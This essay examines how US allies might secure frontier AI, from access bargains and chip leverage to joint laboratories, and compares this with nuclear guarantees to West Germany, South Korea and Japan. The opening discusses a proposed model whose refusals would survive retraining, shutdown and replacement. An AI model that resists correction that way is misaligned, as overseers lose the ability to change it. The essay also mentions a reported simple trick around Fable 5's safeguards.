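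In the plan's optimistic case, the United States gives up little that it wants. It could still become as rich and secure as it liked, and other countries would have less reason to attack its data centres. Chavez notes that in 2007 Washington committed to building future GPS satellites without the ability to deliberately degrade the civilian signal. This is a modest precedent for building a promise into equipment, but a developer can retrain a model more easily than anyone can refit a satellite in orbit.

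Forethought's author sees the same difficulty. For the promise to bind, the refusal would have to survive retraining, a shutdown, a more powerful replacement, new laws and a military attack on the data centres running the model. The United States would in effect have to hand political and military power to an AI permanently, which the author admits might seem insane to Americans. To verify the arrangement, inspectors would have to check the training and also know whether people and other AI systems could overpower the model, which the author compares to predicting "who would win this civil war".

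A later version of the plan, *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, proposes a promise that lasts only two years. That might cover a period in which AI rapidly improves its own software without needing many new chips. Afterwards, progress would depend more on hardware, so the allies' control of chip supplies would matter again. A shorter promise would be easier for Americans to accept, but it would still have to withstand every attempt to remove it in that time. For now, the plan suggests that allies press the US government to disclose the rules its most powerful models follow, and argue that military AI should obey international law. Neither step would stop a government determined to change the rules.

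### Restraint that an ally can take back

An ally could follow this strategy and still forgo frontier AI, keeping at most the emergency fallback that Leicht recommends. But it couldn't accept a ban on hosting data centres, or a promise never to restrict its chip exports, because it would be giving up its means of retaliation. It would also want any pledge not to train frontier models to lapse if its access ended.

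The United States might not offer much in return for restraint on those terms, because it would face fewer rival laboratories but its allies would have more ways to disrupt its own. Stanford FSI expects deals that trade access for security commitments to work best with countries that have something America wants. Where trust is missing, it thinks mutual leverage will matter more than American assurances. An ally with no scarce supplies or good sites would have little to bargain with.

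Chavez instead proposes that Washington limit its own power. It would cut off a trusted partner only for specified reasons, such as sanctions evasion or model theft. It would normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, and it would keep essential services running. The rules could start in export deals and later become law, which a new president couldn't simply revoke. Chavez cites the administration's "ironclad" promise of chips to the United Arab Emirates as a sign that even a non-binding commitment can become hard to break.

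Leicht became less confident in bargaining after the June 2026 cut-off, though he still called access deals and mutual dependence the best available approach. He wrote that the administration hadn't seriously considered the effect on allies, and that no economic incentive really constrained it. If officials don't consider an ally when they make decisions, that ally's threats can't deter them.

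## The case that allies should build frontier AI together

The June 2026 cut-off is the main evidence for the view that no promise of access is good enough. According to NewsTimes' *No Longer a Fable, Not a Myth Either* (2026), US officials told Anthropic that a fairly simple trick could get round Fable 5's safeguards, but gave no detailed written reasons. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Washington wasn't trying to punish anyone abroad, but even an ally with a signed contract and a good relationship with the president would have lost the model.

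In *The Moonshot*, Leicht argues that allies would be foolish to forgo frontier AI if two premises hold. The first is that the best models give their owners a decisive economic and military lead, and the second is that allies can't rely on any American promise of access. A country would then either own a frontier model or be at the mercy of those who do. Leicht thinks nobody contests this logic, though people do dispute the premises, as he once did himself.

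### From importing to building

Early in 2026, Leicht's *Import Imperatives* advised middle powers to buy frontier AI rather than build it. Even their most ambitious projects promised only to match America's computing capacity from a year earlier. In February, Leicht and Ball argued that middle powers should compete to put AI to use, which makes sense if there is plenty of AI to buy. By May, in *Cut Off*, Leicht expected access to become scarce and wanted allies to bargain for it. The June order then persuaded him that bargaining could fail too.

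He changed his mind about American reliability much more than about how hard the task is. He still sees no business case for being second-best, and points out that Elon Musk's xAI now rents its computing power to Anthropic. But he no longer requires the project to make commercial sense, since governments pay for other strategic assets that no investor would fund.

Leicht has not given up on importing either. When Reed (2026) interviewed him a week after the order, he said that allies could probably hedge well enough to end up fine, and that a joint project probably wouldn't happen. But he called a joint project the only way to be certain. Every other strategy depends on something going right, for example competition making AI cheap or slower developers staying close behind the leaders. He invites readers of *The Moonshot* to take it either as a plan or as a demonstration that the plan could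 never work.

### What $500 billion would buy

Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and keep a place open for Britain, Japan and South Korea. His cost estimates for four years add up as follows.

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, with data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit domestic opposition, such as energy subsidies | $80 billion |
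| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented chips and government supercomputers, until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Electricity supply and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

These are guesses, and Leicht warns that the chip and data-centre numbers could be off by a lot. He rejects the much smaller figures people quote for Chinese models because they cover only the final training run. A developer also needs chips for the experiments before that run and for the AI agents that now write much of its code.

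The staff budget would pay for 3,000 technical staff, 150 senior researchers and about seven founders on guaranteed packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars each. Most would have to come from American laboratories and would bring knowledge of those laboratories' methods. Leicht calls this "somewhat legal industrial espionage" and expects it to work less well as the laboratories become more secretive.

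The project would run like a private company and absorb teams from firms such as Mistral and Cohere. Each government would appoint a senior official, whom Leicht calls a czar, to deal with the project. Treasuries would own the company and could sell some of it later, but a government that left early would lose its stake. Leicht expects a rudimentary model within months of the first data centres opening, a few months behind the frontier. He expects a frontier model perhaps two years after launch.

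### Cheaper ways to begin

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Abecassis and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion seven months earlier with much smaller numbers. It projects that in 2028 the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion and the largest computing cluster $20.6 billion. Those figures cover one run and one cluster, but leading laboratories may pay for several a year. The five "gigafactories" that the EU plans for 2027 would hold at least 100,000 AI chips each, which together is about a sixth of the number in Leicht's plan.

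The *Blueprint* proposes that the partnership would try to make up the difference by developing new algorithms and making models reliable enough for industries that can't tolerate mistakes. Leicht thinks this is unlikely to work, because a rich laboratory looking for a new method has a better chance of finding it. The *Blueprint* has a stronger argument about talent. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 either come from countries other than the United States and China or work in them. But that count includes people who now work in America and would have to want to leave.

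The *Blueprint* proposes no fixed list of members. Countries could contribute money, chips, data or people, and might receive rights to the models in proportion to their contributions. The work would take place at a few central sites, whose managers would have freedom to run them.

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Public AI Company" modelled on the European aircraft maker that several governments created to compete with Boeing. The company would combine existing laboratories from countries such as Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and Britain. It would train shared models, and a national company in each country would adapt and run its own version, much as national airlines once flew Airbus planes. It could start with two laboratories and a team of ten, who would spend three months and about $150,000 worth of computing on a first product based on open-weight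 models. A frontier model would come later. The plan is therefore easy to start, but governments would learn little from the early work about whether the company could reach the frontier.

Project Tapestry is the only one of the four under way. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it in April 2026 with Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as chief science adviser. Participants train a shared model further on their own data and send back the changes to its weights, so they never hand over the data. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) calls the aim "anti-capture", meaning that no participant can lose what it has built because somebody else changes strategy. Holding a working copy of the weights gives a country this protection, which no access contract offers.

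AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) describes the first test, which finished on 1 September. Organisations in India, Australia and the United States trained models together without moving their data, and when one site dropped out the others kept working. The test also showed a problem for any coalition whose members have unequal computing resources. The Indian site had more chips and a faster network, so it finished early and took in only a couple of updates from the Australian site. Merging the sites' work half as often made the result about a third worse. Training on local cultural material changed how the model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use.

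### A model for emergencies

A country might want its own model without wanting to match the best American one. Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage* argues for national laboratories that build on the best open-weight models. Countries would still use American models as their first choice, but could fall back on their own if they lost access. The laboratories could cooperate informally and perhaps merge later, which would postpone arguments over who pays and who benefits.

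The author once worked on a British government taskforce that decided against funding a "BritGPT", and now worries that such decisions resemble the World Bank's 1969 advice to South Korea that it had no comparative advantage in steel. By 1981 the Bank was calling the Korean steelmaker POSCO the most efficient in the world. The story is a good warning against treating today's strengths as permanent, but frontier AI models, unlike steelworks, need replacing every year or two to stay competitive.

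Relying on other developers' open-weight models would be cheaper still, as long as those developers keep publishing them. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* finds that Meta's Llama is the most common base for national models, including Saudi Arabia's and Chile's. Meta has since said that its newer Muse Spark model is unsuitable for open release in its current form. Tapestry also depends on other developers' models for now. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* technical website, it will start from an existing open-weight model and train its own once it has enough computing power and data.

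Leicht thinks a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier solves the wrong problem. If Washington restricts access to the best models, followers won't be able to study or copy them, and being second won't protect anyone. If it doesn't, allies can buy them. This argument overlooks partial or short cut-offs. The June suspension ended, and a weaker model could have kept a ministry working in the meantime. A fallback also makes an ally less desperate in negotiations, because it improves the ally's outside option, meaning what it would have if the bargain broke down. But a fallback wouldn't help much against a rival with better cyberweapons, which is the kind of danger Leicht has in mind.

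The *Blueprint* argues that the partnership would have value even if it fell short of the frontier, because its members would still have trained people, data and computing capacity. Leicht answers that governments would then have paid for a frontier model and received a subsidised one that lags behind the leaders.

### Chips and money

At the end of October 2025, the clusters recorded by the research group Epoch AI contained the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States and 79,000 in the rest of the G7 combined. Leicht's plan calls for nearly forty times as many chips as those six countries had, and of a newer type. Supporters reply that the project wouldn't have to match American capacity, because much of that capacity serves customers around the world, while the project would mainly do research and training in its first years.

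Spread over four years, $500 billion is $125 billion a year, or about half a percent of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht compares it to Germany's past special debt packages. He still doubts that any treasury would agree, because nobody can show where the revenue would come from. Tan and colleagues report that in mid-2025 ChatGPT had about 80% of the world's consumer chatbot market, while Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% even in France. Leicht proposes that governments buy the project's models and, if necessary, steer private firms towards them. He criticised this kind of protection in *Import Imperatives*, and now defends it only for a model that really is competitive.

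Leicht told Reed that each six months of delay would add roughly $100 billion to the cost, which would put it close to $600 billion by December 2026.

### American pressure and divided members

The project would aim to end dependence on America, but it would begin by ordering 3 million American chips. The US government could block the sale with export controls, and Leicht finds it hard to believe that a government worried about foreigners using Fable would let them buy the equipment to build their own. American companies could also refuse to supply coding agents, and without them the project's researchers would fall further behind every month. Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones.

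Leicht replies that Nvidia wants more customers and has more influence in Washington than Anthropic does, and that American officials may not take the project seriously enough to stop it. If they tried, the coalition could hold back its own chip supplies, though it could then no longer use that threat to bargain for access. But officials who dismiss the project in its first year could become alarmed in its third, when it had a good model and still needed more chips. Leicht's only answer to retaliation elsewhere, such as tariffs or an end to intelligence sharing over Ukraine, is that allies would need to be stronger in general.

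Military protection matters most in the choice of members. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, partly because they need American security guarantees. They are also among the countries the project could use most, for their researchers and, in the case of Japan and South Korea, their place in the chip supply chain. If he is right, these guarantees already discourage some allies from building frontier AI, even though Washington has never offered them for that purpose.

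The remaining members could still fall out, for instance if Washington offered one of them data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. To prevent this, Leicht would have governments irrevocably commit most of their money and staff in advance. Tan and colleagues worry about governments favouring their own national companies, and cite Gaia-X, a European cloud project, as a politically driven venture that was commercially inefficient. They would rule out permanent national quotas and agree in advance how to shut the company down if it failed. Leicht accepts that some treasuries will insist on local data centres. Such demands tend to lead to quotas.

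guywj would test the coalition first on the cheaper plan of bargaining with pooled chip supplies. Either plan collapses if members break ranks, but the cheaper one would reveal it before anybody had spent $500 billion. The delay would have a price too, if Leicht's estimate is anywhere near right.

Brookings objects that middle powers can't match the superpowers at every stage of AI production and shouldn't cut themselves off from useful partners. This counts against complete self-sufficiency, which none of the four proposals calls for. The *Blueprint*, for instance, proposes concentrating on models and continuing to buy American chips.

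### What exists in late 2026

No government appears to have committed money to Leicht's project, and the *Blueprint* and *Airbus for AI* remain proposals. Governments' AI spending goes mostly to national or EU programmes. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 AI chips, is running, and Germany and Japan have announced national model programmes. The *Blueprint* counts more than €20 billion in EU commitments to computing capacity, but the EU didn't set that money aside for a joint frontier laboratory. Canada's Cohere bought Germany's Aleph Alpha in 2026, but that was an ordinary business deal.

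Tapestry has working code and a schedule. It planned to go from two training partners to many between September and November 2026, and it wants a small model of its own by the end of the year. It would attempt a frontier model no earlier than summer 2027, and only if the consortium finds the chips, data and capital. Its break with America is less complete than its language suggests, since an IBM executive chairs the AI Alliance and the organisation is applying for American tax-exempt status.

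Its main national partner is BharatGen, an Indian government-backed developer. The AI Alliance announced in June that BharatGen would help lead the work on distributed training. According to Analytics India Magazine, BharatGen has 13,640 H100 chips and nearly 10 billion rupees, a little over $100 million, to build models for India. Leicht's budget for renting chips before the data centres open is more than 200 times that sum.

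## Whether guarantees kept West Germany, South Korea and Japan non-nuclear

The nuclear umbrella is a useful model for an AI bargain only if it restrained America's allies. West Germany, South Korea and Japan each moved towards the bomb while they had an American guarantee and American troops on their soil. Interest in the bomb was common among American allies. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) counts about thirty states that have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945, more than half of them on the American side. By the 1970s, five of America's fourteen NATO allies had considered the bomb, compared with one of the seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact.

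A guarantee clearly doesn't stop an ally from being interested in nuclear weapons, and scholars disagree about what kept interested allies from building them. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber 2013) credits the guarantees themselves. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015) argues from the German case that the patron may also have to threaten to abandon the ally. Lanoszka thinks that American troops can keep an ally from starting a programme, but that once it has started, Washington's best way to stop it is to use the ally's economic and technological dependence. The design of an AI bargain would depend heavily on who is right.

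### West Germany, 1954–1969

In 1954 West Germany renounced the production of nuclear weapons on its own territory in return for sovereignty. Soviet conventional forces in Europe were much stronger than NATO's, so West Germany depended heavily on the American divisions stationed there. President Eisenhower's defence policy, the New Look, made West German leaders nervous because it relied on nuclear weapons to save money on soldiers. In 1955 a NATO exercise simulated a nuclear war on the alliance's own territory in which West Germany would have suffered more than five million casualties.

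In July 1956 the New York Times reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cut the US Army by a third. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wrote to the American secretary of state that Europe was losing confidence in the United States. That autumn he predicted in a letter that American troops would leave Germany within four years, and he appointed Franz Josef Strauss, his minister for atomic affairs, as defence minister. By December 1957 West Germany had quietly joined France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons. West Germany's 1954 promise not to make such weapons covered only its own territory, so a joint project abroad didn't technically break it.

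Eisenhower had decided in the autumn of 1956 that he couldn't take divisions out of Europe, partly because of the effect on Adenauer. The troops stayed, but the fear of a withdrawal was enough to move West Germany toward nuclear weapons. Status also played a part. A 1962 State Department report found that the Germans resented British and French nuclear weapons more for political than for strategic reasons.

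Charles de Gaulle, not Washington, ended the joint project when he returned to power in France in June 1958. West Germany didn't try again, but it kept the option of nuclear weapons open for another decade. Adenauer told Kennedy in 1961 that the 1954 promise was binding only while circumstances stayed the same. West German politicians criticised early drafts of a non-proliferation treaty. The country also built up a civil nuclear industry that, by one 1970 estimate, would soon produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year. Washington tried to satisfy the Germans with the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO nuclear fleet with mixed allied crews. Britain and France wouldn't support it, Moscow came to reject any non-proliferation treaty that allowed it, and the Johnson administration dropped it.

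Gerzhoy argues that reassurance alone couldn't have ended this hedging, because an ally in such a dangerous position can never be sure its patron will stay. According to Miller's (2016) summary of the theory in *Article Review 50*, the patron has to threaten to abandon the ally if it builds nuclear weapons and promise to maintain or increase its protection if it doesn't. The threat works best on an ally that depends heavily on the patron's forces. Gerzhoy's central evidence is a February 1968 conversation between Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, and Rainer Barzel, an envoy of Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger. Rostow warned that if West Germany refused to sign the treaty and defended itself with its own nuclear weapons, it would tear the alliance apart and "might well be destroyed".

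Lanoszka doubts that this warning was decisive. German leaders had already ruled out a bomb of their own, the Johnson administration had chosen friendly persuasion, and Barzel apparently left the threat out of his written summary for Kiesinger. Gerzhoy attributes Kiesinger's softer language about the treaty to American pressure, but Kiesinger softened it during 1967, before Rostow spoke to Barzel. Kiesinger also never signed the treaty. Willy Brandt's new government signed it in November 1969, and West Germany ratified it only in 1975. Lanoszka therefore considers German domestic politics a better explanation than American threats.

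A long quarrel over money also suggests that the United States had limited power over West Germany. It wanted West Germany to cover the cost of the American garrison by buying American weapons, and American officials hinted that troops would leave if it didn't. In the first year of a 1964 agreement, West Germany paid $267 million of the $1.14 billion it had promised. But it may have guessed that no president would leave Europe over an unpaid bill, and a German bomb would have been a much more serious provocation. In 1967 the United States, West Germany and Britain agreed that 35,000 American military personnel could be withdrawn. West Germany did not start a new nuclear weapons project in response, perhaps because this time it had helped to negotiate the withdrawal.

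Miller finds Gerzhoy's evidence convincing, but asks how much reassurance an ally needs. West Germany already had a formal treaty and hosted hundreds of thousands of American soldiers as well as American nuclear weapons, yet losing the Multilateral Force still seems to have revived its interest in the bomb. The most plausible reading is that American protection made it safe for Brandt to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while German politics determined when a chancellor would want to.

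### South Korea in the 1970s

South Korea fits the theory of abandonment better. In 1970 the Nixon administration decided, with hardly any consultation, to withdraw one of the two US divisions there, about 20,000 soldiers. President Park Chung-hee responded by exploring nuclear weapons and then starting a secret programme. He was also worried about North Korea, which had sent commandos to kill him in 1968, but Lanoszka argues that the programme makes sense only in light of the alliance.

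Park needed plutonium, so his government arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. It also sought reactors from Canada. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the United States examined such sales more closely and put pressure on both the suppliers and South Korea. American officials warned Park that he was endangering the whole security relationship and threatened to hold up loans for the nuclear power stations that South Korea wanted after the 1973 oil shock. South Korea ratified the non-proliferation treaty in 1975 and gave up the French plant in early 1976.

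Park faced military and economic pressure at the same time, so it's hard to say which persuaded him. Lanoszka thinks South Korea's dependence on non-military American help contributed to the result, but also calls the country an easy target because its programme was still primitive.

The pressure didn't end South Korea's interest either. According to *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha, 2017), a dissertation based on declassified American records, Park switched from seeking an arsenal to seeking the ability to build one later. Then Jimmy Carter planned to withdraw all American ground forces. In 1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States extend South Korea the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had a defence treaty and American nuclear weapons on its territory. The scientist seems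 to have thought a guarantee without ground troops was worth little. Carter eventually dropped the plan, but South Korea kept breaching nuclear safeguards into the early 1980s.

### Japan's choice

Japan studied the bomb but doesn't appear to have started a weapons programme. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, shook Japan's leaders. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato strongly favoured a Japanese bomb, according to the Stimson Center's *Japan’s Strategic Future and Implications for the US-Japan Alliance*, but in 1967 he set out the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, under which Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Alongside these principles, Sato relied on the American nuclear umbrella, which President Johnson had assured him in 1965 would protect Japan.

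In the late 1960s the Japanese government also had experts study whether the country could build a bomb. They concluded that it could, but that doing so would isolate Japan diplomatically and leave its crowded cities exposed. From 1970, either Japan or the United States could end their security treaty. Ladha thinks Tokyo feared that Washington might do so, and leaked the studies to the Americans to secure an extension. The treaty stayed in force.

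If Ladha is right, Japan used its ability to build a bomb to give Washington a reason to maintain the guarantee, which complicates the idea that the guarantee caused Japan's restraint. Few of today's AI middle powers could alarm Washington in the same way by studying whether to build a frontier model.

Japan kept its technical options open. It signed the non-proliferation treaty in 1970 but took six years to ratify it, and it made uranium centrifuges a national priority. It depended on American help for its civil nuclear programme, but Lanoszka finds that this dependence didn't remove American worries. The Ford administration didn't press Japan as hard as it could have, for diplomatic and possibly economic reasons. Lanoszka attributes the ratification to domestic politics and to an inspection agreement Japan had secured.

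Japan's case is therefore weak evidence about the effect of American threats, and other motives make the effect of American reassurance hard to isolate. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made many Japanese hostile to nuclear weapons, regardless of their views on the alliance. Ifri (2026), a French foreign-policy institute, describes Japan's rejection of the bomb as a deliberate choice that its governments have reaffirmed since the 1960s because of constraints that still apply.

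### France built the bomb anyway

France had the same patron and the same main adversary as West Germany. Its nuclear work began in the 1940s, and the Suez crisis of 1956 gave its leaders a strong argument for finishing it. After Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt, Moscow responded with a nuclear threat, and Washington then used economic pressure to make its allies withdraw. France tested its first bomb in 1960.

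France was freer to build nuclear weapons than West Germany. It had signed no equivalent of West Germany's 1954 renunciation, and its neighbours had no recent memory of a French invasion. It had also built its own reactors and plutonium plant, so the United States had few supplies to withhold. Britain got the bomb too, but Lanoszka notes that France, unlike Britain, can maintain its arsenal without American technology. Dalton (2026) adds in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* that both countries armed themselves before the non-proliferation regime existed.

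France stayed in NATO after building the bomb, although de Gaulle withdrew it from the military command in 1966. Chevreuil mentions that the United States even gave the French nuclear programme secret technical help in the 1970s. This is a problem for Gerzhoy's theory, because a patron that keeps protecting an ally after it has built the bomb will find it harder to persuade the next ally that building one means losing its protection.

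### What the statistics show

Bleek and Lorber combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that security guarantees make the countries that receive them significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons. In statistical work, "significantly" usually means that the result is unlikely to be due to chance, and it doesn't indicate how large the effect is.

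Other studies give less support to the idea that guarantees keep allies non-nuclear. Gerzhoy found that 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Lanoszka cites one analysis in which countries with a nuclear protector were about as likely as others to have a weapons programme, though less likely to take it further. A study that checked whether earlier results held up under different measures found only a weak link between alliances and the spread of nuclear weapons.

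The results depend partly on how researchers classify countries. Many studies use a dataset that puts each country into one of four categories: doing nothing, exploring the bomb, pursuing it or acquiring it. Lanoszka complains that such datasets can include Indonesia because of what its leaders said but omit West Germany, Italy and Japan, which acquired the technology to make bomb fuel while deflecting international scrutiny. Counting West Germany and Japan as having done nothing turns two doubtful cases into successes for the American guarantee. Only about thirty countries ever showed interest in the bomb, so reclassifying two or three could affect the results a good deal.

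Even with perfect data, a simple comparison of protected and unprotected countries can mislead, because patrons tend to protect countries that face serious threats, and those countries have the most reason to want a bomb. Suppose that 20 countries are in danger and half of them would seek the bomb without protection. Another 80 countries are safe, and one in twenty of them would seek it. A patron then protects all 20 endangered countries, which halves the number of them that seek the bomb, from ten to five. The protected countries would still seek it at five times the rate of the unprotected ones, 25% compared with 5%.

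| | Countries | Seek the bomb | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Unprotected | 80 | 4 | 5% |

The guarantee has prevented five programmes, but protected countries are still five times as likely as the others to seek the bomb. Researchers can try to correct for this by comparing countries that face similar threats. They can count hostile neighbours and past wars, but a government's fear is much harder to measure. The comparison can also overstate the guarantee's effect if the patron prefers to protect countries that have already decided against the bomb.

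Countries without an American alliance sometimes stopped pursuing nuclear weapons too. Sweden and Switzerland, both neutral, ended their nuclear weapons activity in 1969 and 1970 by Lanoszka's dates, around when West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sweden may have expected American help in a war, but a formal guarantee can't explain either country's decision.

Following one country over time avoids some of these problems, because its location and neighbours stay the same while the guarantee changes. In West Germany in 1956 and South Korea in 1970, nuclear activity increased after leaders came to expect fewer American troops. These episodes are good evidence that weakening a guarantee is dangerous, but they don't show that strengthening one would have entirely removed the interest in nuclear weapons.

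### Asking elites and voters

Survey researchers can vary the guarantee and keep everything else the same, but only in hypothetical situations. One survey presented foreign-policy elites in 16 European NATO countries with different American signals. Support for acquiring nuclear weapons rose modestly when the United States threatened to abandon allies unless they spent more on defence. It rose more when the United States simply reduced its commitment, for example by withdrawing troops.

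This result gives Gerzhoy some support. Lanoszka objects that if fear of abandonment makes an ally want the bomb, threatening to abandon it should make it want the bomb more. The survey suggests that a threat does less damage when the ally can avoid the punishment by complying. However, the threats in the survey concerned defence budgets, and an ally might react differently to a demand that it give up a weapon or a technology.

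Sukin, in *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, questions the assumption that a more believable guarantee makes an ally feel safer. A patron that is very willing to fight for an ally may also be willing to escalate a crisis further than the ally wants, and the ally's territory would suffer first. The ally may then want stronger forces of its own, either to gain influence over the patron or to depend on it less. Sukin tested this on 1,233 people in Britain in April and May 2021. They read about a Russian attack on a NATO country, in versions that made the American guarantee more or less credible, then answered questions about British military spending. A credible guarantee made people more afraid that the United States would drag Britain into a conflict and more willing to invest in British nuclear forces.

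Sukin regards Britain as a hard test because it is unusually close to the United States and its public is relatively willing to use force. But Britain already has nuclear weapons, and paying for more is a much smaller step than building a first one. Voters also don't make that decision alone. The experiment is better evidence that allies fear a reckless patron than that a strong guarantee leads non-nuclear allies to build bombs. An ally that depended on American military AI could easily have the same fear, and better access to the models wouldn't reassure it.

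### Stopping an ally that has already started

Lanoszka's main conclusion is that a patron can prevent an ally's interest in the bomb more easily than end that interest. Once an ally has lost faith in the guarantee, the patron has to repair it, often while the reasons for weakening it still exist.

The case histories mostly support the claim that preventing a nuclear programme is easier than stopping one already under way. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty eleven years after its joint project ended. South Korea resumed suspect nuclear work after Washington thought it had shut the programme down, and Taiwan evaded many American attempts to stop its own. But in the analysis Lanoszka cites of countries with a nuclear protector, protection did more to stop programmes from advancing than to stop countries from having them. The claim is therefore plausible, but the statistics don't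 settle it.

Lanoszka's other claim, that economic and technological dependence is the strongest lever for reversing a programme, has less support. South Korea is the best example, but its programme was young and Washington was also threatening the alliance. West Germany took in large amounts of American dollars and gold and still resisted American demands. Japan relied on American nuclear technology and kept its centrifuges. The lever seems to work when an ally badly needs something it can't get elsewhere, as South Korea needed loans and reactors in 1975. Today's AI middle powers are mostly much richer than South Korea was then, but many of them have a similar need for advanced chips.

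Refusing an ally access to frontier models, however, would give it a strong reason to want its own, whereas refusing South Korea a loan for a power station gave it no new reason to want a bomb. Withholding chips would be closer to the South Korean case, because it would also take away the means of building frontier models.

If preventing a project is easier than ending one, Washington should offer an ally an AI bargain before the ally has a frontier laboratory that staff and ministers have a stake in keeping. But an ally without a laboratory has little to bargain with, so it might do better to start a project and then negotiate over stopping it.

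### The umbrella in 2026

Japan, South Korea and Germany were still under the American nuclear umbrella in late 2026, and none had decided to build a bomb. Japan's government was due to revise its three main security documents at the end of the year. *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) reports that it was considering keeping the Three Non-Nuclear Principles but allowing nuclear weapons into the country in an emergency. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had long wanted to revise the ban on bringing them in, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). Such an exception would make it easier for the United States to protect Japan with nuclear weapons, but wouldn't give Japan any of its own.

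In December 2025, a senior Japanese official said that Japan should possess nuclear weapons. In Jiji Press' *60 Pct in Japan Oppose Possessing Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a poll published the next month, 62.6% of respondents disagreed with the official and 16.7% agreed. The Star's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (2026) describes a survey by CSIS, an American think tank, in which 75% of South Korean and nearly 80% of Japanese strategic elites opposed their country acquiring nuclear weapons or were unsure. Those figures include the undecided, so they probably overstate the opposition.

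The same survey suggests that allies respond to each other's decisions as well as to Washington's. CSIS experts thought that if either country acquired nuclear weapons, this could affect the other more than a cut in American troops would. Govella (2026), in *Behind the Headlines*, finds that either event could change the views of Japanese elites. Whether a guarantee keeps one ally non-nuclear may therefore depend on whether another ally also remains non-nuclear, which a bilateral promise cannot ensure.

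South Korea had reasons to doubt the American view of its main enemy. *The Goldilocks Fallacy* (Sohn and Lee, 2026) quotes a social media post of 16 August in which President Trump described North Korea as "unthreatening and respectful". The Pentagon wanted tactical nuclear weapons to play a greater role in defending allies, but according to Bahk (2026), in *US unlikely to send tactical nuclear weapons back to Korean Peninsula*, the United States was unlikely to return any to South Korea, where it had kept them until 1991.

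Washington has offered South Korea technology instead. In October 2025 the two countries agreed to cooperate on nuclear-powered submarines. Chevreuil interviewed 42 American experts, of whom 14 saw the deal as a way to relieve the pressure for a South Korean bomb. Nine feared it could help South Korea towards a bomb by legitimising uranium enrichment and fuel reprocessing. Privileged access to a technology can satisfy an ally's ambitions, but it can also bring the ally closer to what it was supposed to forgo.

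Germany has again turned to France, this time for nuclear protection. In March 2026 the two governments created a panel on nuclear deterrence, apparently with tacit American approval (Höller, 2026, *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans*). A French nuclear-capable fighter later spent time at a German air base near Cologne (Höller, 2026, *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe*). In July Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that German conventional forces would join a French nuclear exercise that year for the first time. Xinhua's *German, French leaders pledge closer defense cooperation* (2026) reports that Merz presented this as an addition to NATO's nuclear sharing, and that President Macron said France would always pay for its own arsenal. Germany would gain a second nuclear protector, but it would still depend on another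 country's willingness to use nuclear weapons.

Trust in American promises has fallen. Of Chevreuil's 42 experts, 41 thought that allies were already hedging against regional threats and abandonment or would soon do so. Dalton finds at least some public debate in Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine about acquiring nuclear weapons. But an ally would need several years to build an arsenal, and in that time it could face sabotage, Chinese economic retaliation and sanctions required by American law. These dangers discourage allies from building whether or not they trust the guarantees, so their continued restraint in 2026 doesn't prove that the guarantees still reassure them.

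The American attitude to allies acquiring nuclear weapons has also become less predictable. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, has said that the United States would "strenuously oppose" it, but before taking office he argued that non-proliferation should sometimes give way to the balance of power against China. Of the 42 experts, 30 thought it highly unlikely that Washington would formally drop its opposition, while seven considered quiet tolerance increasingly plausible. Some warned that hinting at building a bomb to get better protection, the tactic Ladha attributes to Japan in the 1960s, has become risky because Washington might now tell the ally to go ahead.

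## Whether military protection can make up for an economic loss

West Germany, South Korea and Japan lost very little income by forgoing nuclear weapons, and all three still built nuclear power stations. An ally that leaves frontier AI to the United States gives up a possible industry, so protection would have to make up for a larger economic loss than it did in the nuclear case.

### Arms cost money, alliances cost freedom of action

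Morrow (1993), in *Arms versus allies*, starts from the two ways a state can make itself safer. It can build arms, which takes money away from the rest of the economy, or find an ally, which means dropping aims that conflict with the ally's. Both are unpopular at home, and a government weighs the opposition each provokes against the safety it brings.

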